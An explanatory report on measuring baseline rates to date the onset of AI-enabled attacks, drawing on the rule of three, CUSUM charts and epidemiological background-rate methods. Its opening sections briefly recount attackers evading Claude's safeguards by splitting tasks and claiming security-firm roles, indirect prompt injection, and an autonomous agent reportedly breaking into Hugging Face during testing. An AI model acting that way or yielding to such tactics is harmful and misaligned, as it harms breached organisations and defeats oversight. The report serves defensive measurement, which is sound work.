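# Pre-deployment baselines for detecting the onset of AI-enabled attacks

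## What a baseline is and which dates it can fix

A pre-deployment baseline is a count of how often an attack happens before attackers have access to the AI system that would make it possible or cheap. The count is often zero. An AI-enabled attack is one that an AI system carries out or materially helps with, or one that works by manipulating an AI system. Analysts have to take a baseline for each attack channel, which is a single route of attack that they can count separately, such as fraud emails written by a chatbot or break-ins run by software agents.

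Baselines are needed because the first attack detected may not be the first that occurred. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected a group that it attributes to the Chinese state using Claude to break into technology companies and government agencies. The group had about 30 targets, and the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls this the "first documented case" of a cyberattack run at scale largely without human intervention. Such attacks may have begun then, or earlier ones may have gone undetected. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, and these attackers had split the job into small tasks that each looked legitimate and had told the model that they worked for security firms. Anthropic then improved its classifiers, the programs that sort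 suspect use from ordinary use, so a higher count the following year could come from more attacks or from better classifiers.

In May 2026 Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced "the first time we've identified" an attacker using a zero-day exploit that Google believes the attacker developed with AI. A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers exploit before anyone has publicly disclosed it. In November 2026 Google reported another first, in which attackers found and exploited flaws with no human in the loop. Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the evidence came from a server the attackers had left exposed. If they had secured it, Google might have dated its "first" months later or credited it to someone else. Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*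 (2026) covers the same finding and gives no start date for the operation.

### Five dates

An invented example helps distinguish the dates. A company releases an LLM agent called Heron, a large language model connected to tools so that it can take a series of actions by itself. A gang uses Heron to break into a small accounting firm that keeps no logs, and three weeks later into a hospital supplier whose web server logs every request. Months later, an analyst works out what Heron's traffic looks like and finds it in the supplier's logs, and her employer then writes up the finding.

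| Date | What happens | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The AI system becomes available to people who might misuse it | 1 March |
| First real use (onset) | Somebody attacks a real target with it | 11 April |
| First trace | The earliest surviving record of such an attack | 2 May |
| First recognition | Somebody understands what the record shows | 14 September |
| First publication | The public hears of it | 20 October |

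News reports would date the arrival of Heron attacks to September or October, but the date that matters is 11 April, which only the gang knows.

Outside observers can tell that onset was no later than the first trace, on 2 May. To set an earliest date, they need a credible zero, which is a period when somebody looked for such attacks, using a method that would have caught them, and found none. If a university had been watching in that way until 31 March, onset would lie between 31 March and 2 May. Strictly, a zero shows only that attacks were rarer than some rate, and that rate depends on how much the university watched. If nobody was watching, observers cannot set an earliest date. Statisticians call this left-censoring, meaning that the event had begun before observation started, so its true start is unknown.

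Using the release date as the lower end instead mostly works for attacks with Heron itself, apart from leaks and early testers. It doesn't work for the wider channel of break-ins run by AI agents, because the gang, or another one, could have used an older agent in January. It also assumes that the attacks began after the release, so an analyst who uses it cannot then offer their start as evidence that the release caused them.

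The date of the first trace can also change. Suppose that in November another firm searches its stored logs for Heron's traffic and finds some from 21 April. The upper end of the interval moves eleven days earlier, but the dates of recognition and publication do not change.

Real accounts often fail to distinguish these dates. Anthropic detected its espionage campaign in September 2025 and banned accounts over the following ten days, but a later Anthropic post refers to the campaign "we disrupted in November 2025", the month it made the campaign public. The FBI was more careful in an alert about ARTEX, an open-source tool for automated security testing that criminals have adopted. By Markovic's account of the alert, attackers had used the tool "since at least August 2026", which means that use began no later than that month and may have started earlier.

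Epidemiologists faced the same difficulty long ago and wrote definitions for it. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 41 outbreaks and similar events in five countries. It dated detection to the first record "by any source or in any system", which corresponds to the first trace. It dated emergence to the day cases rose by a predetermined amount above the baseline if the disease was already circulating, or to the day the first known patient fell ill if the disease was new to the area. The median gap between emergence and detection was 6 days, but the longest was 157, and the most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease. Officials had picked these events partly because the data existed, so the usual gap may well be longer. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious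 Disease Detection, 1996–2014* likewise dates an outbreak's start, discovery and public announcement separately, each by the earliest qualifying event. Doctors have an advantage over security analysts because they can ask a patient when the symptoms began.

Several practical judgements depend on the onset date. If AI agents were already breaking into servers in February, Heron's release in March did not start the break-ins, even if the September headlines suggest it did. If Heron's developer added a safeguard in June, a first sighting in September looks like a failure of the safeguard. But if the attacks began in April, the safeguard came late, and its effect should be judged by whether attacks fell after June. The onset date also matters for judging forecasts. In April 2026 Sandra Joyce of Google Threat Intelligence said that fully agentic, mass-scale attacks were not yet widely observed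 and that she expected them "very, very soon", as Mitchell reported in *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (2026). Google's November finding seems to support her forecast, though one exposed server is not obviously "mass-scale". Without a start date, it is also hard to say how much of what Google found was already under way when she spoke.

### The terms of measurement

Most traces sit in telemetry, the activity records that software and network equipment routinely send back. To find an attack there, an analyst needs a signature, a pattern that identifies it. In the espionage case, part of the signature was speed, and Anthropic took sustained rates of several operations per second as proof that no person was at the keyboard. Once analysts have a signature, they can run a retrospective search of old data to see whether the attack was already there, but only if somebody kept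 the data and it includes whatever the signature refers to. Old incident files are often no help. MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that the security industry uses to classify attack techniques, does not yet cover an AI agent's autonomous decisions, as Anthropic points out, so an investigator who used it to classify an early case had no label for the feature that later analysts would search for.

A honeypot is a decoy computer or service with no legitimate users, so any contact with it is suspect. This makes it much easier to tell attackers from customers. Honeypots attract attackers who scan widely, but a group with 30 chosen targets would probably never touch one.

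A detector's sensitivity is the share of real attacks it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless or non-AI cases it wrongly flags. Suppose a detector for AI-written fraud emails has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. An analyst runs it on a million emails from 2015, when no chatbot could have written them, and gets about 10,000 flags, all of them mistakes. Those 10,000 flags are the detector's baseline. An analyst who ran the detector only on this year's mail would mistake a similar number of false flags for attacks. Converting a count of attacks into a rate also requires the denominator, which is the number of cases examined, here one million.

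People in the industry use these terms loosely. Joyce told Mitchell that Google's older method of searching criminal forums had "a 90% false positive rate". She presumably meant that nine in ten alerts were wrong. If real threats are rare enough, that can happen even when a tool wrongly flags only a tiny share of harmless messages.

Sensitivity is usually the harder number to get, because measuring it requires known attacks. It is not public for the monitors that matter most. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), which tested tools for spotting harmful requests to AI models, had to leave out the in-house systems of companies such as Anthropic and found no public evaluation of them. If one of those companies reports that it saw no attacks of some type in a given year, outsiders cannot tell how likely it is that its monitors missed some.

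### Three kinds of attack, three kinds of baseline

Criminologists sort AI crime by the AI's role. Hayward and Maas (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and crime*, distinguish crimes with AI, against AI and by AI. Tong (2025), in *The New Actor*, uses much the same division, treating AI as a tool, a target and possibly an offender in its own right. The division is useful for measurement because each kind of crime needs a different baseline.

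When people use AI for familiar crimes, the crime has a long history and only the AI share is new. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 49,711 complaints in 2001 and 1,008,597 in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The report labels 22,364 of the 2025 complaints, or 2.2 percent, "AI Related," with losses of $893 million. Government Technology's *The FBI Is Now Tracking AI Scams, and the Losses Are Huge* notes that this was the first time in more than two decades that the FBI had formally tracked AI-related fraud. The AI share presumably started near zero, but the official series begins three years after ChatGPT opened to the public in late 2022, so it doesn't include that starting level.

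Even the 2.2 percent figure is uncertain. The FBI counted complaints that referred to AI and said the true number could be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. A victim who never suspects a cloned voice will not mention one. The count could also be too high, since a frightened grandparent who reports a cloned voice may have heard an ordinary impostor. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, says that every attacker now uses AI "in some capacity". This does not really conflict with the FBI's figure, because Hultquist was making an assumption about any use of AI, while the FBI was counting complaints that mentioned it. AI use and AI-related complaints therefore need separate baselines.

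Attacks on AI systems are different because there was nothing to attack before those systems were deployed. The clearest case is indirect prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in a web page or document to steer an AI system that reads it. The true rate was necessarily zero until such systems were reading the web, so no archive is needed to prove it. Archives can, however, supply the false-positive rate by showing how often old, innocent pages happen to match the signature. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found 15,300 confirmed instances in 1.2 billion web addresses, or roughly 13 per million. This is not strictly a rate of attacks, since site owners planted some of the instructions defensively to control what AI agents do with their pages.

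Some AI agents attack without being told to. In January 2026, *AI crime* (Maras, 2026) still described crimes by autonomous systems as an "anticipated evolution". In July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a break-in that an autonomous agent had carried out from start to finish. According to *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026), the agent was OpenAI's and got in during security testing. Google's November case differs because a person had built the system to attack, though no human steered the individual attacks. A comment in the system's configuration file labelled the access keys as being for "auto-exploitation".

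For agents that act on their own, the starting rate is again zero, but attacks become possible before the public release, when a developer first gives an agent tools and a network connection, perhaps in a test that outsiders don't know about. The natural denominator is the number of times developers and users have run such agents, and developers hold most of those records. A victim's logs may show that an agent broke in, but they will rarely show whether anybody asked it to.

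Maras said "we don't really know" how common AI crime is overall. She attributed this to the lack of agreed categories and of any standard way to collect the data.

### Before which model?

"Pre-deployment" refers to the time before a nearly fixed date for a single product, but for a channel the date depends on which system the analyst means. Developers release new models every few months, so a count made between two releases is post-deployment for the older model and pre-deployment for the newer one.

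Models that anyone can download make this worse. Once an attacker has a copy on their machine, the developer can't withdraw it or see how it is used, and the attacker can combine it with other models. The system on Google's exposed server used several leading commercial models together with models that ran locally. It is unclear which model's release date should count for such a system. Arguably none should, because the software that connects the models and passes work between them has its own date. Anthropic expects this surrounding software to distinguish dangerous attackers more than the techniques they use.

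One solution is to define "before" by AI capability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sets its baseline as a world where attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to solve even the easiest of the test tasks the paper uses to measure AI's help. It estimates this baseline using statistics mostly from the previous two to three years, and argues that AI was still of little use to attackers then. As support, it notes that in May 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5 percent of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The definition is good, but the evidence does not quite meet it, since a model that solves an eighth of the exercises has probably solved the easy ones. Some of the baseline data may therefore already include a little AI help, which would make AI's later effect look smaller than it was.

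A usable baseline therefore has to specify the channel, the system or level of capability it precedes, and the period of observation. A count of agent break-ins made in December 2026, for example, cannot show how common they were before Claude or GPT-4o, but it can serve as a baseline for the next model.

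## What a count of zero proves, and how a change is detected

The university in the Heron example had found no attacks by AI agents up to 31 March. An analyst can use that zero, the number of sessions the university examined and the sensitivity of its detector to calculate an upper limit on the attack rate.

### The rule of three

A session is one visit to a server by one person or program. Suppose that a fraction p of all sessions are agent attacks. A given session is then harmless with probability 1 − p, and if sessions are independent, all n of them are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

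(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. Taking logarithms of both sides gives −np ≈ −3.00, so p ≈ 3/n. After a million sessions without an attack, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is three per million. If the true rate were any higher, the university would have had more than a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one attack.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand called this the "rule of three" in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths. They applied it to published series of appendix and gall bladder operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of an injured major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could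 still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. The approximation is good even for small samples. For 20 patients it gives 15 percent, and the exact answer is 14 percent.

In security too, a count of zero from a small sample is weak evidence of absence. The 2026 survey of instructions planted on web pages found about 13 per million addresses. At that rate, a researcher who checked 100,000 addresses would expect 1.3 cases and would find none about 27 percent of the time.

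Even a large sample with no attacks only puts an upper limit on their rate; it doesn't establish when they began. If the world's servers handled a billion sessions while the university was watching, a rate of three per million would mean 3,000 attacks, all on servers outside the university.

The calculation so far assumes that the university would have recognised every attack. If its detector has sensitivity s, an attack occurs and sets off the detector in a fraction ps of sessions. The rule of three bounds that product, so ps ≤ 3/n, and the bound on the attack rate itself is

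p ≤ 3/(ns)

With a million sessions, no detections and a sensitivity of 50 percent, the upper bound on the attack rate is six per million sessions. It rises to 30 per million at 10 percent sensitivity and 300 per million at 1 percent. If the sensitivity is unknown, a count of zero puts no upper bound on the attack rate, because a detector that cannot recognise the attack will report zero however often it occurs.

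One way to measure sensitivity is to stage attacks and count how many the detector catches. Suppose it catches 10 out of 20. That gives an estimate of 50 percent, but a detector with a true sensitivity of 30 percent would catch at least 10 about one time in twenty. A cautious analyst would use 30 percent, which raises the bound from six to ten per million. Confidence in that bound also falls to about 90 percent, because either the sensitivity bound or the bound from the zero count could be wrong.

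Staged attacks will usually resemble known attacks. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reviewed a trial of intrusion detectors for the American defence research agency DARPA and noted that detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors. A pre-deployment baseline is meant to help detect attacks that nobody has seen yet, so a sensitivity measured on known attacks probably overstates how many of these would be detected.

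The bound is also easy to misuse as an estimate. An insurer that multiplied six per million by all the sessions its customers handle would be pricing in attacks that nobody has observed. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire in such later calculations, and argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative". The paper recommends a Bayesian approach, in which the analyst expresses what is already known about the rate as a probability distribution, called a prior, and then updates it with the zero count. For agent break-ins, the prior could reflect how badly the models of the time did on hacking exercises. Analysts who try to avoid this judgement with a "neutral" prior still have to choose which one to use. After a million clean sessions, two common choices give average rates of about one per million and half that.

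### False alarms and rare attacks

Detectors also flag harmless sessions. Even a very good detector might do so once per million sessions on average. A flawless detector would flag the same number if one session in a million were an attack. A single detection in a million sessions therefore cannot show whether there were no attacks or a few.

Axelsson calculated what share of a detector's flags would be right on a small office network that writes a million log records a day. He assumed two break-in attempts a day, each leaving traces in ten records, for a total of 20 intrusion records. A detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000 would raise about 10 false flags a day, so about two-thirds of its flags would be right. If it caught only 70 percent of the intrusion records, that share would fall to 58 percent. But if it caught all of them and wrongly flagged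 one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2 percent of its flags would be right. The false-positive rate thus matters far more than the sensitivity. People who ignore how rare attacks are commit the base-rate fallacy and will trust the alarms far too much. Several of the detectors whose test results Axelsson reviewed had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than his scenario required.

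He assumed two attempts a day because real figures were hard to find, and that rate is high for a new attack channel. If the same network suffered one agent attack a year, it would have one attack in about 365 million records. Over that year, the same detector would wrongly flag about 3,650 records and correctly flag ten.

Axelsson was worried about a security officer who has to decide whether to act on each alarm. A researcher measuring a baseline has an easier task, since she doesn't need to know which alarms are real, only how many to expect when none of them are. As with the 2015 emails, she can measure this floor directly on data from before the attack was possible. If the detector flags 8 sessions in 10 million from such a period and 30 in 10 million from this year, about 22 of this year's flags need another explanation. (Turning that excess into a share of all cases also means correcting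 for the attacks the detector misses, a calculation that matters most for AI-written text.)

The rule of three also applies to the detector's false-positive rate. If the detector flags nothing in a million old sessions, that rate could still be as high as three per million, so one flag in a million new sessions is weak evidence of an attack. Suppose that nothing has changed and the two samples are the same size. Each flag is then equally likely to fall in either sample. The chance that all of them fall in the new one is one half for one flag, one quarter for two, and about 3 percent for five, which is the smallest number that brings the chance below the usual 5 percent threshold. If the old sample is 20 times larger than the new one, a single new flag is just enough, because it had only a 1 in 21 chance of falling there. This is a reason to collect far more data before a deployment than seems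 necessary at the time.

The old data must also resemble the new data in everything except the attack, which is hard to achieve for AI agents. A signature based on speed, like Anthropic's, might flag very little in server logs from 2021. In 2026 it would also flag shopping assistants, coding tools and other legitimate agents, so false alarms would have increased even if attackers had changed nothing. Axelsson suspected a similar flaw in the DARPA trial, where the attacks differed between the training and test data but the harmless traffic did not. A detector that recognized too narrow a range of traffic as normal would have seemed more accurate in that trial than it was.

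### Detecting a rise with a cumulative sum

Comparing two large samples works well for retrospective studies, but someone watching a weekly count has to decide when a few high numbers are more than luck. Suppose a monitor flags an average of two sessions a week, a mix of false alarms and older kinds of attack. If the flags are independent, a week with five or more will still occur by chance about once in 19 weeks, so an alarm set at five would go off two or three times a year without any real change. An alarm set at eight or nine could miss a lasting rise to an average of five a week.

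E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, published a solution in 1954, originally for quality control in factories. His cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive weeks:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the count in week t, and k is a reference value between the normal rate and the higher rate we want to detect. The sum rises when the count is above k and falls when it is below k. It never drops below zero, so a long quiet spell does not offset a later rise. An alarm goes off when the sum passes a threshold h.

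The best k is the weekly count that the two rates explain equally well. For independent events, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between a feared rate b and a normal rate a is x ln(b/a) − (b − a), where x is the week's count. This is zero when x equals (b − a)/ln(b/a), which *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* (Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues, 2026) gives as the standard choice for k. For a normal rate of 2 and a feared rate of 5, k is 3/ln 2.5, or about 3.27, so three flags in a week are slight evidence for the normal rate and four are slight evidence for the feared rate.

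With a threshold of 5, six weeks of counts might go like this:

| Week | Count | Count minus k | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1.27 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −2.27 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.27 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | +1.73 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 6 | +2.73 | 4.46 |
| 6 | 7 | +3.73 | 8.19 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in week six, but the sum was last at zero at the end of week three, so the estimated start of the rise is week four. *Bias of Estimator of Change Point Detected by a CUSUM Procedure* (Wu, 2004) showed that this estimate is biased. It is too early if the sum was already climbing by chance when the change occurred, and too late if a quiet week after the change sent the sum back to zero. It also dates only the rise in the count, and the attacks may have begun earlier, when they were too few to move the sum. Epidemiologists use other methods to estimate a start date from the first few cases.

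A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but takes longer to detect a real change. If the normal rate really is two a week, a threshold of 5 gives a false alarm about once a decade on average, and a jump to five a week sets off the alarm in about four weeks.

### When the baseline is wrong

These figures depend on the normal rate being right. Suppose the analyst assumed two attacks a week but the true rate was always three. The sum would fall much more slowly in ordinary weeks, because three is only just below 3.27, and false alarms would come about twice a year instead of once a decade. If a new model came out shortly before a false alarm, the analyst might wrongly blame the model.

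Overestimating the baseline rate hides real changes. If the true rate was one a week and attacks push it to three, a typical week's count is still below k, and the alarm would take about six months on average. An analyst who had known the true rate and wanted to detect a rise to three would have set k at 1.82, and the sum would have climbed by an average of more than one point a week.

Analysts usually have to estimate the true rate from a limited stretch of past data. Heidema and colleagues simulated what happens when analysts treat that estimate as exact. In 40 to 60 percent of cases, depending on the setting, the resulting chart gave false alarms more often than its designer intended. Earlier statistical advice was to collect at least 200 periods of baseline data. With weekly counts, that takes almost four years, far longer than the gap between new AI models. Even 200 periods are not enough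 for rare events. When the true rate was one event in ten periods, the interval between false alarms still varied widely from chart to chart after 1,000 periods of baseline data.

The method fails when the baseline is all zeros, as it often will be for AI-enabled attacks. An estimated rate of zero makes both k and the threshold zero, so any single event sets off the alarm. This treats a count of zero as proof that the rate is zero, and the first false positive would count as the start of a new kind of attack.

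Heidema and colleagues solve this by setting the threshold for the highest rate that the baseline data plausibly allow. For m periods with no events, that rate is 3/m, which is the rule of three again. They tested a version of the method on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, using clinic records of travellers returning from 86 countries. The baseline was 2014 to 2016, and they left out the Caribbean because a major outbreak there would have distorted it. For 2017 to 2023, the ordinary CUSUM raised 26 alarms, of which 14 matched outbreaks in published reports. The corrected one raised 10 alarms, of which 9 matched.

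The correction removed eleven false alarms but missed five real outbreaks that the ordinary CUSUM had caught. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what follows an alarm. A mistaken travel warning does considerable harm, but if an alarm only prompts an analyst to read a few server logs, a false one wastes little time, and the ordinary CUSUM may well be better. These counts are also approximate, because the researchers treated an alarm as false if they found no report of an outbreak, and some outbreaks go unreported.

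### Assumptions that fail in practice

The rule of three applies only to independent observations, and attacks tend to come in campaigns. Suppose the university's million sessions came from the servers of 200 departments, and that an attacker who picks a department makes hundreds of attempts on it. The count of zero is then based on 200 independent observations rather than a million. With perfect detection, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/200, or 1.5 percent, on the share of such departments that attackers had picked. Clustering also affects the CUSUM, because one busy attacker can produce high counts several weeks in a row. Heidema and colleagues warn that dependence between periods and seasonal patterns can both increase false alarms.

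Coverage has to stay the same too. In the traveller data, a rise in chikungunya cases could mean more infection or more travel, and the records do not show which. A company that doubles its number of honeypots will also record more attacks, even if attackers' behaviour has not changed. Dividing by the number of honeypots helps if the new ones attract as much traffic as the old ones, but a honeypot in a different country or on a different cloud service may not.

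Detectors change as well, usually because somebody has improved them. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus*, a study of a mosquito-borne disease in Western Australia, notes that new surveillance methods can make incidence appear to change when it has not. Anthropic's improved classifiers could have the same effect. The simplest remedy is to run the old and new versions side by side for a while and compare their counts on the same traffic. A CUSUM alarm also does not identify the cause of a rise. In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, a study of maternity records, the method detected a year in which 27 newborns were in poor condition, when 17 would be expected at the usual rate. The study recommends checking that the data are accurate before looking for any other cause.

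Unlike diseases, attackers can learn how they are being monitored and adapt. Axelsson observed that once a detection product is on sale, its makers cannot keep its signatures secret, and skilled intruders will vary their methods to get past it. If some attackers recognise the university's sensors and stay away, or know the detector's signature and avoid matching it, the detector's sensitivity to those attackers is zero. Staged attacks would not reveal this unless the people staging them tried as hard to avoid detection. The bound of six per million would then apply only to attackers who took no such care, and the most capable groups could be attacking at any rate.

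## How epidemiology measures background rates and dates first cases

Vaccine safety offers the closest existing model for a pre-deployment baseline. Regulators know roughly when a new vaccine will arrive and which illnesses people may blame on it, so researchers can measure how common those illnesses are beforehand. They need this baseline because some of the millions of people vaccinated will fall ill soon afterwards by coincidence.

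In 2006 Israel interrupted a flu vaccination campaign after four people died within 24 hours of their injections. The deaths turned out to be coincidental, since age and illness had put all four at high risk of sudden death. The campaign then resumed. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2013) cite the episode in *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China* as a reason to calculate in advance how many coincidental events to expect.

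### Observed and expected cases

The expected number of coincidental cases after vaccination is the number of people vaccinated, multiplied by the usual rate of the illness and by the length of time doctors watch for it. For example, Wang and colleagues estimate that ten million people watched for six weeks would have 7.71 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves, without any vaccine. Ten million people watched for six weeks add up to about 1.15 million person-years (a person-year is one person observed for one year), so the estimate implies a rate of about 0.67 per 100,000 person-years.

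The expected number of cases depends heavily on that rate. Wang and colleagues also give 11.74, based on the higher rate among men in urban Beijing. HealthDay reported that a 2009 study in *The Lancet* put the number at 21.5 for the United Kingdom. Suppose doctors then see 13 cases. If 7.71 were expected, chance alone would produce 13 or more only about 5 percent of the time, and a regulator would have reason to investigate. If 11.74 were expected, chance alone would produce that many 39 percent of the time.

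Observed and expected cases also have to be counted equally thoroughly. Wang and colleagues calculate that about 11 sudden cardiac deaths would follow within a day of vaccinating 10 million people in China. They conclude that coincidence easily explains the four deaths officials reported after swine flu vaccination. They may be right, but a count well below the expected number could also mean that doctors did not report some deaths, and the comparison might then hide a real risk.

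The covid-19 vaccines prompted a much larger effort. Li, Ostropolets and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the background incidence rates of adverse events of special interest*, fixed a list of 15 events in advance, including stroke, heart attack and Guillain-Barré syndrome. They then measured how often each had occurred from 2017 to 2019 among 126.7 million people, using 13 databases in eight countries. A fixed list stops researchers from searching through hundreds of illnesses for one that happens to have risen. The team also fixed the diagnosis codes for each event, and for most events they counted a case only if the person had gone a year without one, so that a follow-up appointment would not look like a new case. The paper came out six months after vaccination began, but this didn't affect the baseline because the records dated from before the pandemic.

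Some of the variation Li and colleagues found was due to age. In one American database, the heart attack rate rose from 28 per 100,000 person-years in men aged 18 to 34 to 1,400 in men over 85, so any comparison has to adjust for age. But rates also differed between databases for people of the same age and sex, even though the researchers had used the same definitions and code for every database. Among women aged 65 to 74, the rate of deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot, usually in the leg) ranged from 387 per 100,000 person-years in a British database to 1,443 in an American one, an almost fourfold difference. The British database held no information on hospital admissions, which may explain part of the gap, but the researchers found no consistent pattern across illnesses. An analyst who took the expected number from the British database and the observed number from the American one could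 find a large risk where none existed. Li and colleagues therefore recommend taking both numbers from the same database.

Comparison with historical rates can still raise many false signals. Li, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, tested the approach on four groups of older vaccines, including those against swine flu and human papillomavirus (HPV), in four American databases. They chose 93 negative controls, which are outcomes that the vaccines could not plausibly cause. At the usual 5 percent threshold, a sound method would raise false signals for about 5 percent of these controls. In most analyses, this method did so for between 20 and 100 percent. It was much better at detecting increases in risk. When the researchers added simulated cases to make an outcome 1.5, 2 or 4 times as common in the four weeks after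 vaccination, the method missed no more than 20 percent of these increases.

The false signals arise largely because people who get vaccinated differ from the general population. Some have chronic illnesses that led them to seek the vaccine, while others are unusually careful about their health. Adjusting for age and sex helped, but 12 of 13 analyses still flagged at least 40 percent of the negative controls. The researchers also measured the background rate only in the period after a random doctor's visit, because people are usually vaccinated at such a visit. For the swine flu vaccine, this cut false signals from 100 to 50 percent in one database but raised them from 50 to 80 percent in another. Combining the two adjustments was more reliable, and cut false signals for the HPV vaccine from 70 to 30 percent in one database.

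The most effective remedy was calibration, which uses the negative controls to measure how wrong the method tends to be. If outcomes unrelated to the vaccine typically appear 1.4 times as common after it, and quite often twice as common, then a ratio of 1.8 for a suspected side effect is unremarkable. Calibration brought false signals down to about the intended 5 percent, but it also made the method miss more of the real effects in every scenario tested.

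Estimates were also unstable at first. They settled within two or three months for vaccines that many people took quickly, but sometimes had not settled after a year for vaccines with slower uptake.

### Microcephaly in Brazil

In the second half of 2015, doctors in north-east Brazil began to report many babies with microcephaly, an abnormally small head that often reflects brain damage. Laboratories had identified the Zika virus in the region that April. Health officials needed the normal rate of microcephaly to know how unusual the cases were, but they didn't have a good estimate of it.

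Brazil recorded 147 cases of microcephaly in 2014, or about 0.5 per 10,000 births. The average in other countries was about ten times higher, according to *Erratum* (Schmidt, 2016), a correction to an earlier article on Zika. *Prevalence and clinical profile of microcephaly in South America pre-Zika* (2017) later estimated that doctors in South America had been diagnosing 2,000 to 2,500 cases a year among nearly 7 million births, or roughly 3 per 10,000. At that rate, Brazil would have had about 900 cases in 2014, six times as many as it recorded.

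Reporting of microcephaly had not been compulsory, and the criteria were unclear. According to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Genetically Determined Microcephaly in Latin America*, detection in the region relied heavily on the first doctor to see the baby. *High Background Congenital Microcephaly in Rural Guatemala* reports that the main Latin American registry network had counted only babies whose heads were more than three standard deviations below average size, but newer definitions used two. If head sizes follow a bell curve, about 13 babies in 10,000 fall below the stricter limit and about 228 below the looser one. This change in definition alone could make seventeen times as many babies eligible.

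In December 2015 Brazil's health ministry set the head circumference limit for microcephaly in full-term babies at 32 centimetres. *Risk of microcephaly after Zika virus infection in Brazil, 2015 to 2016* gives this definition a sensitivity of 86.0 percent and a specificity of 93.8 percent, based on only 31 cases. At that specificity, screening all newborns would wrongly flag about 620 in every 10,000, far more than the number with microcephaly.

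That same month, researchers in the north-eastern state of Paraíba tried to reconstruct the missing baseline. Soares de Araújo, Regis and colleagues (2016), in *Microcephaly in north-east Brazil*, asked nurses at 21 maternity centres to go back to their delivery-room books, where staff routinely wrote down each baby's head circumference. The nurses retrieved measurements for 16,208 babies born between 2012 and 2015. How many of them had microcephaly depended on the definition:

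| Definition | Babies | Per 10,000 | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 32 cm at full term (health ministry) | 1,272 | about 820 | 16 |
| Far below a standard growth curve | 678 | about 420 | 6 |
| Small in proportion to body length | 803 | about 500 | 11 |
| All three | 316 | about 195 | 3 |

Official records for the state showed 6.4 per 10,000 over the same years, and even the strictest count in the table is 30 times higher. The numbers had been above expectations since late 2012 and peaked in mid-2014, more than a year before the alarm. Grens reported the finding in *Brazil's Pre-Zika Microcephaly Cases* when reviewers had confirmed about 400 of some 4,700 suspected cases and ruled out 700. Some people were already questioning whether Zika was the cause.

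Nearly 6 percent of the babies in the Paraíba sample had heads between 31 and 32 centimetres, so a small measuring error could move many of them across the cutoff. The researchers had suggested that nurses pick a random tenth of each month's births, but nurses choosing records during a national alarm may have been more likely to notice those with small heads. The figures therefore don't show that thousands of babies had damaged brains before Zika. The severe cases, which are more informative, were about as common as in other countries and rose significantly from the third quarter of 2015.

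Later evidence shows that the increase was real. *The association between Zika virus infection and microcephaly in Brazil 2015–2017* (Brady, Osgood-Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019) examined national records of 6.9 million births. It concentrated on 2,791 babies whose brain scans had confirmed abnormal development, so overcautious head measurement could not explain these cases. Zika explained the pattern of cases better than dengue, chikungunya, a cattle virus or contaminated water, and the risk was concentrated in pregnancies exposed during roughly the first six months. Reports of other birth defects did not rise over the period, as they probably would have if doctors had simply become more willing to report problems. These reports therefore served much the same purpose as the negative controls in the vaccine study.

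The poor baseline made the size of the effect uncertain. Brady and colleagues estimated that 41 in 10,000 babies of mothers infected during pregnancy had the condition, with a fairly narrow 95 percent interval of 34 to 49. To calculate the relative increase, they also needed the risk without Zika, which they could only model. They estimated a national rate of 0.94 per 10,000, with an interval of 0.02 to 2.71. The estimated increase in risk was about 17-fold, but the interval ran from 3-fold to 369-fold. Because of the same uncertainty, other causes could account for anywhere between 149 and 1,854 of the 2,791 cases.

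The start of the Zika outbreak was also unclear, because reliable nationwide surveillance began only in December 2015, after the virus had been circulating for 9 to 22 months. Brady and colleagues lacked full exposure histories for more than 3 million pregnancies, including many from the first wave of microcephaly.

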